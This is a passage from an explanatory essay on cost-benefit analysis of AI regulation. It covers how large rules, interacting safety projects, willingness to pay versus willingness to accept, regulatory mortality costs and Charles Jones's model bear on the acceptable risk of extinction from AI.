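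The second test was the Nam Theun 2 hydropower dam in Laos. The World Bank estimated that the dam would cost up to about $240 million a year during construction and bring in up to $250 million a year afterwards. Total consumption in Laos was around $2.5 billion, so construction took about a tenth of it. For η up to 1.5, the standard method got the verdict right but the amount badly wrong. For η between about 3 and 3.75, it got the verdict wrong. The project could pass on the path without the dam when it reduced welfare, or fail on the path with the dam when it raised welfare. Those values of η are high, but Dietz and Hepburn note that economists often regard anything from 1 to 4 as appropriate.

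The Laos dam may be the more useful comparison for AI because others can reproduce the analysis without a complex climate model. Dietz and Hepburn extended Laos's past growth into the future and compared total utility with and without the dam. An AI rule that might change the growth rate is harder to analyze this way, because past growth describes at most one of the two paths, with the rule or without it.

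### A rule that prevents a fivefold rise in consumption

Suppose average consumption today is 100. Without a certain AI rule it would reach 500 in ten years, and with the rule it stays at 100. (These numbers are invented.) Look only at the tenth year, and set pure time preference to zero. The rule costs 400 units of consumption in that year, and an analyst who values each of them as people value a unit today counts a loss of 400. But most of the 400 would have gone to people who were already much richer than anyone is now. The exact loss, in units of today's marginal utility, is

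[u(500) − u(100)] / u′(100).

This is 100 × ln 5 ≈ 161 with η = 1, and 100² × (1/100 − 1/500) = 80 with η = 2.

| How the analyst values the lost 400 | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At today's marginal utility | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Exactly | 400 | 247 | 161 | 80 |
| At marginal utility in the richer world | 400 | 179 | 80 | 16 |

The first row overstates the rule's cost because it uses the path with the rule, and the last row understates it because it uses the path without the rule. Suppose the rule prevents harm worth 100 in the same units. At η = 1 it should fail, because its cost of 161 is more than 100, but it would pass using the last row's figure. At η = 2 it should pass, but it would fail using the first row's figure.

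The exact loss also has an upper limit when η is above 1. At η = 2, it cannot exceed 100, even if the rule prevents a thousandfold rise in consumption. Charles Jones's model of AI growth and existential risk depends heavily on this property.

The standard method makes the opposite error when a disaster takes people below today's level of consumption. If consumption fell from 100 to 50, the method would put the loss at 50, when the exact loss is 69 at η = 1 and 100 at η = 2. The method therefore overstates the growth that a safety rule gives up and understates the harm that it prevents, and both errors make the rule look worse. If the disaster struck after AI had made everyone rich, and still left them richer than they are now, the method would overstate the lost growth but would not understate the harm.

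The discount rate has the same problem, since the Ramsey formula depends on the growth rate, and growth here is either zero or about 17.5% a year. With η = 1 and no pure time preference, the analyst can discount at either 0% or 17.5%, which gives the 400 a present value of 400 or 80. The correct value is 161, which requires a rate of about 9.5%. The analyst can't get that rate from either growth path alone and has to calculate total utility on both to find it, at which point the discount rate is no longer needed. With η = 2, the two candidate rates are 0% and 38%, and the correct one is 17.5%.

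A US agency would instead use the official discount rates of 3% and 7%, and report a loss of 298 or 203, respectively. Both figures are well above the exact loss at η = 1 or η = 2. This difference matters for a real rule only if something like a fivefold rise is at stake.

### How large are the actual proposals?

US GDP is roughly $30 trillion a year. American companies are spending several hundred billion dollars a year on chips and data centres for AI. For 2026, we assume a round $600 billion, or 2% of GDP.

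AI reporting and audit rules are marginal when measured by their compliance costs. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule would cost $750,000 a year, which is one part in 40 million of GDP and one part in 800,000 of AI investment. An audit regime costing $500 million a year would take one part in 60,000 of GDP and one part in 1,200 of AI investment.

It is harder to tell whether a waiting-period rule is too large for the standard method, because its cost depends on how much AI would otherwise add to growth. The table shows how far consumption would fall below its path without the rule, first if AI adds one percentage point a year to growth and then if it adds eight, which would bring total growth to about 10%. The second row assumes the wait cuts the number of model generations by a third, the upper bound for a 90-day wait. All three rows assume developers never catch up.

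| Rule | AI adds 1 point a year | AI adds 8 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| A single 90-day wait | 0.25% | 2% |
| A 90-day wait before every generation, after ten years | 3.3% | 23% |
| A three-year pause | 3% | 21% |

In an economy of today's size, 0.25% is $75 billion a year and 21% is more than $6 trillion. If η = 2 and a rule lowers consumption by x%, an analyst who uses the standard method and values the loss on the path without the rule underestimates it by x%. If AI adds one percentage point to growth, a single wait is therefore marginal for the economy as a whole, and a three-year pause is borderline. The analyst would underestimate the pause's cost by 3%, which is less than the uncertainty in any estimate of that cost. If AI adds eight points, the repeated wait and the pause are both clearly non-marginal, and the error is more than a fifth.

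So people who expect AI to be an ordinary technology and rule out a catastrophe can use the standard method to estimate the cost of even a pause without large errors, but people who expect explosive growth can't.

A large regulation can also change prices, which Dietz and Hepburn set aside to concentrate on total consumption. A pause that halted half of AI investment would withdraw some $300 billion a year from the markets for chips, electricity and construction. Much of that money would go to other uses, so the $300 billion wouldn't all be a loss, but the analyst couldn't value the freed chips and power at the prices from before the pause.

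A cheap rule can also be non-marginal if the harm it makes less likely is large enough. If quarterly reports slightly reduced the chance of a disaster that halves consumption, the reports would still cost little, but at η = 2 the analyst would have to value the loss from that disaster at twice its dollar amount.

### Rules that pass one by one and fail together

The White House reviews regulations one at a time, but several rules that are each small enough for the standard method may together be too large for it. Hoehn and Randall (1985), in *A Theory of Benefit Cost Analysis for Complex Regulatory Programs*, examined what happens when analysts value each part of a large programme as if it were the only change and then add up the results. In one air-quality case, doing so overstated the total benefit by about 35%, and the benefit of particular parts by more than 400%.

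The benefits of several policies, valued separately, can't always be added together, partly because people have limited budgets. A household with $50,000 a year might be willing to pay $5,000 for any one of twenty improvements, but it can't pay $100,000 for all of them. The effects of policies can also overlap. Suppose audits and licensing would each halve a 10% risk of some accident. Either one alone would remove five percentage points, but together they would remove only 7.5, because the second would halve the 5% risk left by the first.

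Policies can also reinforce each other. For example, incident reports might make audits more effective. In *Too Many Proposals Pass the Benefit Cost Test* (1989), Hoehn and Randall find that this requires a direct link between the policies, strong enough to outweigh their competition for people's money. They also show that the errors accumulate as the number of policies grows, so programmes whose costs exceed their benefits start to pass.

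The solution is to value the whole package at once, or to value its parts in sequence, assuming for each part that the earlier ones are already in force. Both methods give the same total, but the value of each part depends on its place in the sequence, so there is no single correct way to divide the benefit between audits and licensing.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, apply similar reasoning to disasters. In their simplest example, two disasters will each halve consumption at a future date unless people prevent them. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. With η = 2 and no discounting, people would give up as much as 40% to prevent one disaster, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both. After paying 40% for the first, they would give up at most a third of what they had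 left for the second, less than the 35% it costs. Total welfare is −5 if they prevent neither disaster, −4.73 if they prevent both and −4.62 if they prevent one, so they should prevent only one.

A second disaster makes it more valuable to prevent the first. If there were only one, people would give up 33% to prevent it instead of 40%, because they would expect to be richer and would miss the lost consumption less.

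In the full model, consumption grows steadily and several kinds of disaster strike at random, each cutting consumption permanently by some fraction. Let w be the share of consumption that people would give up for ever to be rid of one kind of disaster, and τ the share that it would actually cost. Martin and Pindyck convert both into utility terms:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1.

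For η above 1, benefits in this form add up across projects while costs multiply. The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / [(1 + K₁)(1 + K₂)…].

So if society is going to prevent disaster 1, it should also prevent disaster 2 only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁, whereas the ordinary test requires only a ratio above 1. Starting with the best single project and working down the list can also lead to the wrong plan. In one of their examples with three disasters, the first is the best to prevent if society can prevent only one, but the best overall plan is to prevent only the other two.

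Martin and Pindyck then roughly estimate the costs and benefits of averting seven real threats. In every case the benefit exceeds the cost, so averting each threat would pass a cost-benefit test if it were analyzed separately.

| Threat | Cost, % of consumption | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Prevent? | Willingness to pay, η = 4 | Prevent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2 | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
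| Climate catastrophe | 4 | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3 | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3 | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2 | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2 | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1 | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |
| All seven together | | 33.9% | | 44.2% | |

At η = 4, the separate figures add up to 91% of consumption, about twice what people would give up for all the projects together. Martin and Pindyck call their estimates speculative, particularly those for terrorism and viruses, and it would be a mistake to treat the table as policy advice on earthquakes. The interaction between the projects doesn't depend on the exact figures, but it disappears at η = 1, where the ordinary test works.

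AI is not on the list, but the formula shows what adding it would involve. Take a rule that lowers consumption permanently by 3%, like the three-year pause in the slower-growth case. On its own it would need to be worth 3% of consumption. With η = 2, and with the five chosen projects going ahead, it would need to be worth about 4.3%. With η = 4 and the four projects chosen there, it would need to be worth about 11.8%. (This leaves the other benefits as they are, although a new threat in the background would raise them somewhat.)

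That hurdle may be too high for some AI rules. If the same rule also made bioterrorism less likely, the analyst should treat the two threats partly as one, which the model allows. Martin and Pindyck also concede that the ordinary test would work again if projects and disasters changed the growth rate of consumption instead of its level. They think this is less realistic for costs in general, but it could fairly describe a waiting period that slows every generation of models. The model also can't handle human extinction, because when η is above 1, the loss of utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero.

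### Can anyone cost a rule that remakes the system?

All these corrections assume that the analyst can predict what the world will look like under the rule. Scholars of financial regulation have argued for years over whether that is possible. Gordon (2014), in *The Empty Call for Benefit-Cost Analysis in Financial Regulation*, argues that it is impossible for any major rule. Cost-benefit analysis grew up in health, safety and environmental policy, where the important quantities come from nature. Lowering the legal limit for a chemical, for example, doesn't change how toxic it is. The financial system, by contrast, is the product of earlier rules and people's adaptations to them. A major new rule changes that system, so data from before the change are a poor guide to the rule's effects.

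Jeffrey Gordon's main example is the money market fund, an investment that competes with bank deposits. In the law professor Eric Posner's retelling, in *The Empty Call for Benefit-Cost Analysis in Financial Regulation by Jeffrey Gordon*, rules from the 1970s allowed these funds to exist, and savings and loan associations couldn't compete with them for money. The government responded by deregulating the associations, which then destroyed themselves. An analyst assessing those rules in the 1970s would have had to foresee all of this.

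Posner grants that the example shows how unpredictable financial rules are. But he and the economist Glen Weyl still consider finance better suited to cost-benefit analysis than the environment or safety, where the analyst must first put a price on lives. Financial markets produce a vast amount of data, and most of what a financial rule affects is already in dollars. An article from the Cato Institute calls it a "bizarre anomaly" that the financial agencies don't use the method.

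Others side more with Gordon. Cochrane (2014), in *Challenges for Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, observes that an environmental rule deals with a simple action such as releasing a pollutant, while a financial rule's effects come mostly from how people, markets and politicians react to it. He considers this a great challenge for formal analysis but still suggests ways to structure one. Coates (2015), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, works through six actual rules, including bank capital requirements and a mortgage reform, and opposes having courts enforce quantification. Posner and Weyl reply that expert judgement, which Coates sometimes recommends instead, provides no standard for telling a good rule from a bad one.

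Gordon's line between natural and constructed systems is less sharp than he makes it. He himself describes a proposal to require separate seats for babies on aeroplanes. Airlines would charge for the seats, some families would drive instead, and more babies would die on the roads than the rule saved in the air. Analysts could estimate that result even though it depends on how families react to a price. Whether such an estimate is possible seems to depend on whether people have faced a similar choice before and left some record of what they did.

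Past data predict some effects of AI regulation better than others. A rule doesn't change how much electricity a data centre draws, and a company's payroll is a good guide to the cost of its paperwork. But a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations gives developers a reason to keep training runs just below it, and a long pause in one country gives them a reason to move to another. Last year's count of large training runs would then be a poor forecast of next year's. Dietz and Hepburn similarly warn that a large policy may change the statistical relationships that analysts use to predict its effects.

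Posner and Weyl's answer works only for the costs of AI regulation. Share prices, chip prices and sales figures provide plenty of evidence on what a pause would cost, but no market prices the chance of losing control over a model. Gordon's objection is therefore stronger for frontier AI than for banks. Officials still have reason to forecast the effects of a rule. Anyone who judges a 90-day wait to be a sensible trade-off has already guessed how developers will respond to it, and an analysis at least puts that guess on paper where others can dispute it.

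Gordon's practical advice may be more useful for AI than his objection. He would give regulators enough information to see problems developing, and the power to change the rules as they learn. Quarterly reports from AI developers would supply some of that information, and the standard method can estimate their cost.

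## How do income effects change what people would pay or accept?

A heater owner who would pay $1.42 a year for a safer valve would accept almost exactly the same amount to go without it. But if a rule changes incomes appreciably, or removes a large risk of death, what people would pay can be a small fraction of what they would accept. This income effect arises because paying makes people poorer, compensation makes them richer, and people value safety differently at different incomes.

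### Two prices for the same change

The standard test adds up compensating variations (CVs), which value a policy as if it were already in force. John Hicks's alternative is the equivalent variation (EV), the sum that would have the same effect on the person as the policy if it never went ahead. With y for income and v for well-being, as before, it solves

v(no policy, y + EV) = v(policy, y).

For someone who gains from a safety rule, the equivalent variation (EV) is their willingness to accept (WTA) payment to go without the rule, rather than their willingness to pay (WTP) to have it. For someone who loses from the rule, the EV is negative, and its size is the amount they would pay to stop the rule.

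Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, prefer the phrase "willingness and ability to pay", since nobody can pay more than they have. Willingness to accept has no such limit, although poorer people will usually accept less. They also point out that if a government adopts a policy and then repeals it, everyone ends up where they started, but an analyst who values the gain by willingness to pay and the loss by willingness to accept records a net loss.

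Robert Willig showed in 1976 that analysts can usually ignore the difference when a policy only changes the price of something people buy. Let S be the consumer surplus at stake, which is the difference between what a person would have paid for a good and what it costs them. Let e be the income elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when income rises by 1%. Then, approximately,

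(WTA − WTP) / S = e × S / y.

Suppose an AI rule raises software prices and costs a household with an income of $50,000 about $500 in surplus. With e = 1, the gap is 1% of $500, or $5, which is far smaller than the error in any estimate of the $500. The approximation gets worse as S grows relative to income.

Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that the gap between WTP and WTA can be large for changes in quantity, such as cleaner air or a lower risk, contrary to what some economists had thought. The gap depends on roughly the income elasticity divided by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily money can replace the good. If a household loses one chatbot and can buy another that is nearly as good, the elasticity of substitution is high and the gap is small. If nothing can replace what the household loses, that elasticity is close to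 zero and WTA can be infinite, even if WTP is modest.

### A 1% risk and a 20% risk of death

Money can make up for a small loss of safety, because a person who faces a slightly higher risk from one source can buy a safer car to offset it, but it can't make up for near-certain death. A simple model shows how quickly the gap between what people would pay and what they would accept grows as the risk rises.

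Set a person's yearly consumption to 1. Let well-being be v + ln c while the person is alive and 0 when dead, where v is now a constant for the value of being alive, and set v = 6. A year of life is then worth six times a year's consumption. (The numbers are illustrative, but for someone who spends $50,000 a year and has 45 years to live they imply a value of a statistical life of $13.5 million, close to the official figure.)

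Suppose the person faces a risk p of losing the rest of their life, and could pay a share w of consumption every year to remove it. The most they would pay makes safety at the lower consumption exactly as good as the risk at full consumption:

v + ln(1 − w) = (1 − p)v, so w = 1 − e^(−pv).

Now suppose the person is safe, and someone offers them an extra share a of consumption every year to take on the risk. They can enjoy the money only if they survive:

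(1 − p)(v + ln(1 + a)) = v, so a = e^(pv/(1 − p)) − 1.

The standard method ignores both curves and multiplies the risk by the value of life, which gives pv.

| Risk of death | Linear VSL method | Exact WTP | Exact WTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 26% | 37% |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 95% |
| 20% | 120% | 70% | 348% |
| 50% | 300% | 95% | about 40,000% |

At a 1% risk, the choice among the three columns hardly matters. At 20%, a person on $50,000 a year would pay about $35,000 a year to remove the risk but want about $174,000 a year to take it on. The linear figure is more than the person has, so they couldn't pay it, yet it is only about a third of what they would accept. If η is 2 instead of 1, and a year of life is still worth six times consumption, no amount of money is enough for a risk above about 14%, because well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption rises.

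In surveys and experiments, people ask for far more than this model predicts. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell's review found that willingness to accept (WTA) was about seven times willingness to pay (WTP) on average. Many of the goods were as cheap as a coffee mug, so an income effect can't explain the gap. People may weigh losses more heavily than gains, misunderstand the question, or bargain. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Public Goods* attributes part of the gap to experimental design, including methods that give people no reason to answer truthfully.

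The availability of substitutes also seems to matter. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found a smaller gap for ordinary private goods than for public and non-market goods. In the experiments reported in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Kliebenstein, 1994), willingness to pay and willingness to accept converged for candy bars and mugs but not for a reduction in health risk. These studies don't measure what people would accept for a 20% risk of death, because no experimenter could offer them one.

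### May developers impose the risk, or may the public refuse it?

Suppose a company wants to release a model that exposes everyone to the 20% risk, and would gain the equivalent of 200% of yearly consumption for each person exposed. If the law lets the company go ahead, the public would have to pay it to stop, and could offer at most 70%. If the law lets the public refuse, the company would have to buy their consent, which would take 348%, far more than it would gain. In both cases the side with the legal right keeps it, so a cost-benefit test that starts from the existing law will favor keeping that law.

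Using WTP therefore assumes that developers have the right to impose the risk, while using WTA assumes that the public has the right to refuse it. This choice changes the result only if the developer's gain lies between the two values. For a 1% risk, the values are 5.8% and 6.2% of consumption, so very few cases fall between them, but for a 20% risk they are 70% and 348%.

The main argument for WTA is consent. People who never agreed to a danger shouldn't have to pay to avoid it, and under WTP a danger to poor people counts for little because they can't pay much. The public is safe from a dangerous model before it exists, so releasing it takes that safety away. American law already follows this principle in some areas. A patient can refuse an operation, and an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until regulators have certified it. The Sanders-Casar bill would similarly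 require federal approval for advanced AI.

Using willingness to accept (WTA), however, gives a veto to anyone whose price is infinite, and almost every new technology puts some people at risk without their consent, as cars do to pedestrians. Willingness to pay (WTP), by contrast, keeps the analysis within what a society can spend. The right to refuse a loss could also protect people who benefit from AI. A patient whom an AI-designed drug would save might demand an unlimited amount to give it up. An analyst who values AI's risks at WTA and delayed cures at WTP assumes that people are entitled to safety from AI but not to its benefits. That assumption may be right, but it needs a separate justification.

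The 2003 version of Circular A-4 allows either measure but recommends WTP, partly because it is easier to measure. Survey researchers also favour WTP. Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith find that these researchers increasingly face policy problems where a WTA question seems the most reasonable one, but that most are reluctant to ask it because they doubt the answers and are unsure when the question is appropriate. Favouring WTP does little harm for ordinary rules. The official value of a statistical life comes largely from the extra pay that workers accept for riskier jobs, which is a form of WTA, and agencies can use it as WTP because the risks are so small.

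Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, argues that the choice between WTP and WTA often doesn't matter. If the same people bear a rule's costs and enjoy its benefits, they either want the rule or they don't, whichever measure the analyst uses. A rule that removes the 20% risk but costs everyone 80% of their consumption fails on WTP, because people would pay only 70%. It also fails on WTA when that is measured for people already living under the rule. They would have only 20% of their consumption left and would accept another 40% to take the risk back. Repeal would give them 80%, so they would choose it. The WTA of 348% doesn't apply to them because it is for someone with full consumption.

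When some people gain and others are harmed, Hammitt prefers to ask directly whether the benefits justify the harms rather than hide that question inside a technical dispute. This seems right for AI, where a company's owners and the people exposed to its models overlap only partly. But an agency that must publish a total still has to choose a measure, and for a large risk it should report both willingness to pay and willingness to accept.

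### When a rule and its repeal both pass

When willingness to pay is below willingness to accept, the usual problem is that neither adopting a rule nor repealing it passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. Scitovsky found the opposite case, in which both pass. This can happen when a policy changes both what the economy produces and how wealth is distributed.

Lina and Omar are the only two people in an imaginary economy that produces AI services and nursing care. Lina gets 2 units of well-being from each unit of AI and 1 from each unit of care, while Omar gets 1 from each unit of AI and 2 from each unit of care. A licensing rule would cut AI output from 10 units to 6 and free enough workers to raise care from 6 units to 10. It would also make Lina rich, because she owns the only company with a licence.

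| | Lina has | Well-being | Omar has | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 AI | 8 | 6 AI, 6 care | 18 |
| Rule | 6 AI, 6 care | 18 | 4 care | 8 |
| Rule, with Lina compensating Omar | 5 AI | 10 | 1 AI, 10 care | 21 |
| Repeal, with Omar compensating Lina | 10 AI, 1 care | 21 | 5 care | 10 |

Before the rule is adopted, an analyst would recommend it, because Lina could compensate Omar and leave both better off. Once it is in force, the analyst would recommend repeal, because Omar could compensate Lina and leave both better off than they are under the rule. Before the rule, Omar has most of the income and wants care, so the economy that produces more care looks better. Afterwards, Lina has most of the income and wants AI, so the economy that produces more AI looks better. Scitovsky proposed accepting a change only if it passes this compensation test and its reversal fails. Here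 both the rule and its repeal pass, so his criterion gives no answer.

In practice, analysts add up CVs at market prices instead of checking whether goods could be shared out differently. Robin Boadway discovered a separate problem with this method. *The Boadway Paradox Revisited* explains that the sum of CVs is generally positive for a pure redistribution, even though the redistribution makes the economy no more efficient.

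Suppose that, in the economy without the rule, the government transfers goods from Omar to Lina until she has 10 AI and 2 care and he has 4 care. Total output is unchanged. Lina now buys both goods, so AI costs twice as much as care, say $2 and $1. Her goods are worth $22, and she would need only $8 to be as well off as before, so her CV is +$14. Omar's goods are worth $4, and he would need $9, the price of 9 units of care, so his CV is −$5. The sum is +$9, so the transfer passes the cost-benefit test. Reversing the transfer also passes. AI then costs $1 and care $2, Omar's CV is +$10, Lina's is −$7, and the sum is +$3.

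No payment could turn that $9 into a gain for both of them. At the market price, Omar could restore his old well-being with 9 units of care, but the economy produces only 6. If Lina tried to compensate him, the price of care would rise and the apparent surplus would disappear. *The Boadway Paradox Revisited* removes the paradox by using a "compensated equilibrium", roughly one whose prices already reflect the compensation, so that the sum for a pure redistribution is zero.

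Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, conclude that economists should stop adding up CVs to judge policies. They consider the ethical judgments behind the sum indefensible. They also show that the sum can be positive when no potential Pareto improvement exists, as with Lina and Omar, so it can be positive both for a policy and for undoing it, even when Scitovsky's problem doesn't arise. If the government can make lump-sum transfers, a positive sum is necessary for a potential improvement but not sufficient. Ruling out these reversals would require all households to have nearly identical preferences, of a kind where moving a dollar from one household to another leaves total demand for every good unchanged, and real households don't have such preferences.

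In a related result for taxes, *The Use of the Compensation Principle in Evaluating the Efficiency Costs* finds that the correct test for a potential Pareto improvement is a weighted average of households' compensation measures, which depends in principle on how costs and benefits are spread. Lozada (2020), in *Consumer Surplus, the Coase Theorem*, argues more generally that the set of efficient outcomes changes whenever the distribution of income changes. If so, an analyst cannot identify a single efficient amount of AI safety without first considering who will own the AI companies.

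The sum of compensating variations (CVs) is least reliable for policies that change relative prices. A rule on heater valves barely changes them, so its sum is a fair guide to whether the winners could compensate the losers. A long pause could lower the incomes of chip-makers and programmers relative to everyone else's and change what the economy produces. An analyst can calculate the sum for adopting the pause and then for lifting it, each at the prices that would follow. If both sums are positive, or both are negative, they don't settle whether to pause.

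### Do regulatory costs kill people?

Income effects may also change how many people die. Poorer people spend less on medicine, safer cars and better housing, so a safety rule that makes people poorer could cause deaths. In 1992 the Office of Management and Budget suspended its review of a rule on air contaminants at construction and maritime workplaces because its costs might cause more deaths than the rule prevented. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) recounts that Congress called two of the office's analysts to testify and that government auditors criticised their reasoning.

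The earliest estimates came from the statistical link between income and mortality. Keeney (1997), in *Estimating Fatalities Induced by the Economic Costs of Regulations*, calculated one extra death for every $5 million of regulatory cost if everyone pays the same amount, and one for every $11.5 million if people pay in proportion to income. American estimates of this kind range from about $8 million to $26 million per death in 2015 dollars.

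The auditors objected that a correlation doesn't show that low income causes the deaths. Illness also makes people poor, and education may improve both income and health. When V. Kerry Smith and colleagues added more controls to one cross-country study, the effect shrank to a tenth of its size and lost statistical significance. Studies of sudden changes in income give mixed results. One study of Swedish lottery players found that a win lowered the chance of dying, while another found no effect on adult mortality. Americans who received higher pensions because of a change in Social Security law died at higher rates.

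Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, avoids the correlation by deriving the number from theory:

cost that leads to one death = VSL ÷ share of an extra dollar that people spend on health.

The reasoning is that people who spend sensibly on their own health buy safety until the last life saved costs them about one VSL. If they spend 10 cents of each extra dollar on health, losing ten VSLs of income cuts their health spending by one VSL and leads to one death. Broughel and Viscusi put health spending at 10.9% to 17.8% of income and assume that it rises by 0.7% when income rises by 1%, so people spend between 7.6 and 12.5 cents of an extra dollar on health. With a VSL of $9.4 million, every $75 million to $123 million in costs leads to one death. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi 2021) raised the midpoint to $108.5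 million.

This method avoids relying on a doubtful correlation, but it makes a strong assumption that people's health spending saves lives at the rate the VSL implies. Plenty of medical care doesn't extend life. Broughel and Viscusi also leave out risky habits, though they cite studies in which extra income led people to smoke more or gain weight. On the other hand, they leave out spending on food and housing, which also protects health, and this makes their estimate of deaths too low. The mechanism is plausible, but the number of deaths is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

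In the slower-growth case, the single 90-day wait for AI costs about $75 billion a year. If every $108.5 million in costs leads to one death, the wait would cause roughly 700 deaths a year, or 3,000 to 9,000 using the older statistical estimates. The true number could be lower because the costs might fall first on shareholders of AI companies, who can lose money without cutting back on medical care. If the wait also reduced by 1 in 30,000 the yearly chance of a disaster that killed everyone in the United States, it would save about 11,000 lives a year on average, more than the deaths in any of these estimates. If it didn't lower that risk at all, there would be nothing to offset the deaths.

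Broughel and Viscusi suggest that agencies could also include these deaths in a rule's net benefits, but that would probably count part of the cost twice. At one death per $99 million of cost, and $9.4 million per death, the deaths add 9.5 cents to each dollar of cost. People would have spent roughly that much of the dollar on health, so the dollar already includes it. The deaths belong in a separate comparison of lives lost and saved. A rule can save more lives than it loses even if it costs far more per life saved than a cost-benefit test would allow.

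## How does risk aversion change the acceptable risk from AI?

In the last section's model, a person with η = 2 would not accept a risk of death above about 14% for any amount of money. Advanced AI might present everyone with a similar trade-off at once, between much higher incomes and some chance of human extinction. Economists have calculated how large a chance of extinction society should accept for a given amount of growth. Their answers range from about 2% to more than 90%, mostly depending on the choice of η.

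### How long to run the AI

The best-known model is in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), where the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when AI progress should continue and when it should stop. The numbers here come from the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

Suppose society can switch on an AI for as long as it likes. While the AI runs, consumption grows by 10% a year, and each year brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. When society switches it off, the growth and the danger both stop. (Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", and he lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once to keep the algebra short.) Well-being is

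u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1−η), or u(c) = ū + ln c when η = 1,

and death counts as zero. The constant ū is the value of being alive. Without it, u would be negative for every η above 1, and the model would rank death above life.

An average American consumes about $40,000 a year and, as in the last section, values a year of life at about six times that amount. Jones sets ū to match this value. If c is consumption relative to today's level, well-being is 6 + ln c at η = 1, 7 − 1/c at η = 2, and 6.5 − 1/(2c²) at η = 3. All three formulas give 6 at today's consumption, where c = 1.

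Running the AI for one more year adds a share g to consumption and carries a chance h of losing everything. With v(c) for the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, society should keep going as long as

h × v(c) < g.

If AI raises economic growth (g) to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction (h), society should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and how quickly depends on η, the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

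| η | Rise in consumption | Years of running the AI | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice in every row of the table is not to run the AI at all. A year of life is worth six years' consumption even at the start, and running the AI now yields only five for each expected year of life lost. So a society with η = 1 would run the AI for forty years at 1% risk and not at all at 2%, and nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell the two apart.

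After allowing for the risk, the forty years at η = 1 are worth as much as a safe, permanent doubling of consumption, while the four and a half years at η = 2 are worth as much as a safe rise of about 9%. A society with η = 2 would therefore lose far less than one with η = 1 if it refused this AI by mistake.

### The largest one-off risk worth taking

A simpler version drops the choice of running time. AI multiplies everyone's consumption by k, for good, and carries a single chance p of extinction. Society should accept if the chance of surviving times well-being in the richer world is at least well-being today:

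(1 − p) × u(k) ≥ u(1).

The largest acceptable risk is therefore

p* = 1 − u(1)/u(k).

For a tenfold rise at η = 2, u(10) is 7 − 0.1 = 6.9, and p* is 1 − 6/6.9, or 13%.

| Rise in consumption | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 8.9% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 19% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Thousandfold | 54% | 24% | 14% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certainty | 25% | 14% | 7.7% |

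These are break-even points, so they are higher than the risk a society would choose if it could stop earlier. For example, when η = 1, a 55-fold rise breaks even at a 40% risk, while Jones's society stops at 33%.

The columns flatten because well-being has a ceiling when η is above 1. At η = 2 the ceiling is 7 and the average American is at 6, so unlimited consumption can add only 1, whereas extinction takes away all 6. In general, the upper limit on acceptable risk is 1 / (1 + (η − 1)v), where v is today's value of a year of life. At η = 1 there is no ceiling, because each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being.

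The ceiling matters even more if AI development is a series of gambles. Suppose society takes a tenfold rise at the largest acceptable risk, survives, and is then offered another tenfold rise. At η = 2, the largest acceptable risk is 13% the first time, 1.3% the second and 0.13% the third, and the total risk never exceeds one in seven, however many offers follow. At η = 1, the figures are 28%, 22% and 18%, and a society that keeps accepting such offers will almost certainly destroy itself eventually.

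The formula gives implausible results at low levels of consumption. At η = 2, well-being falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and at η = 3 it falls to zero at about $11,000. Billions of people live on less than that, and they don't behave as if they would be better off dead. At η = 1 the zero point is about $100 a year, which is much more plausible. A constant η of 2 or more, combined with an American value of life, therefore can't describe everyone alive today. This doesn't prove that it is wrong about the very rich, but it is a reason for caution in applying the same curve to people with a thousand times today's consumption, since nobody has observed such lives.

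### Explosive growth and longer lives

Jones also has a fuller model, in which growth takes time and the economy grows 2% a year without AI. Society either adopts AI for good or never does, and if it adopts AI, it faces the risk of extinction once, at the start. People die at a rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and the planner discounts by a further 1%. The most extreme case is a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

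| What AI delivers | η = 1.01 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
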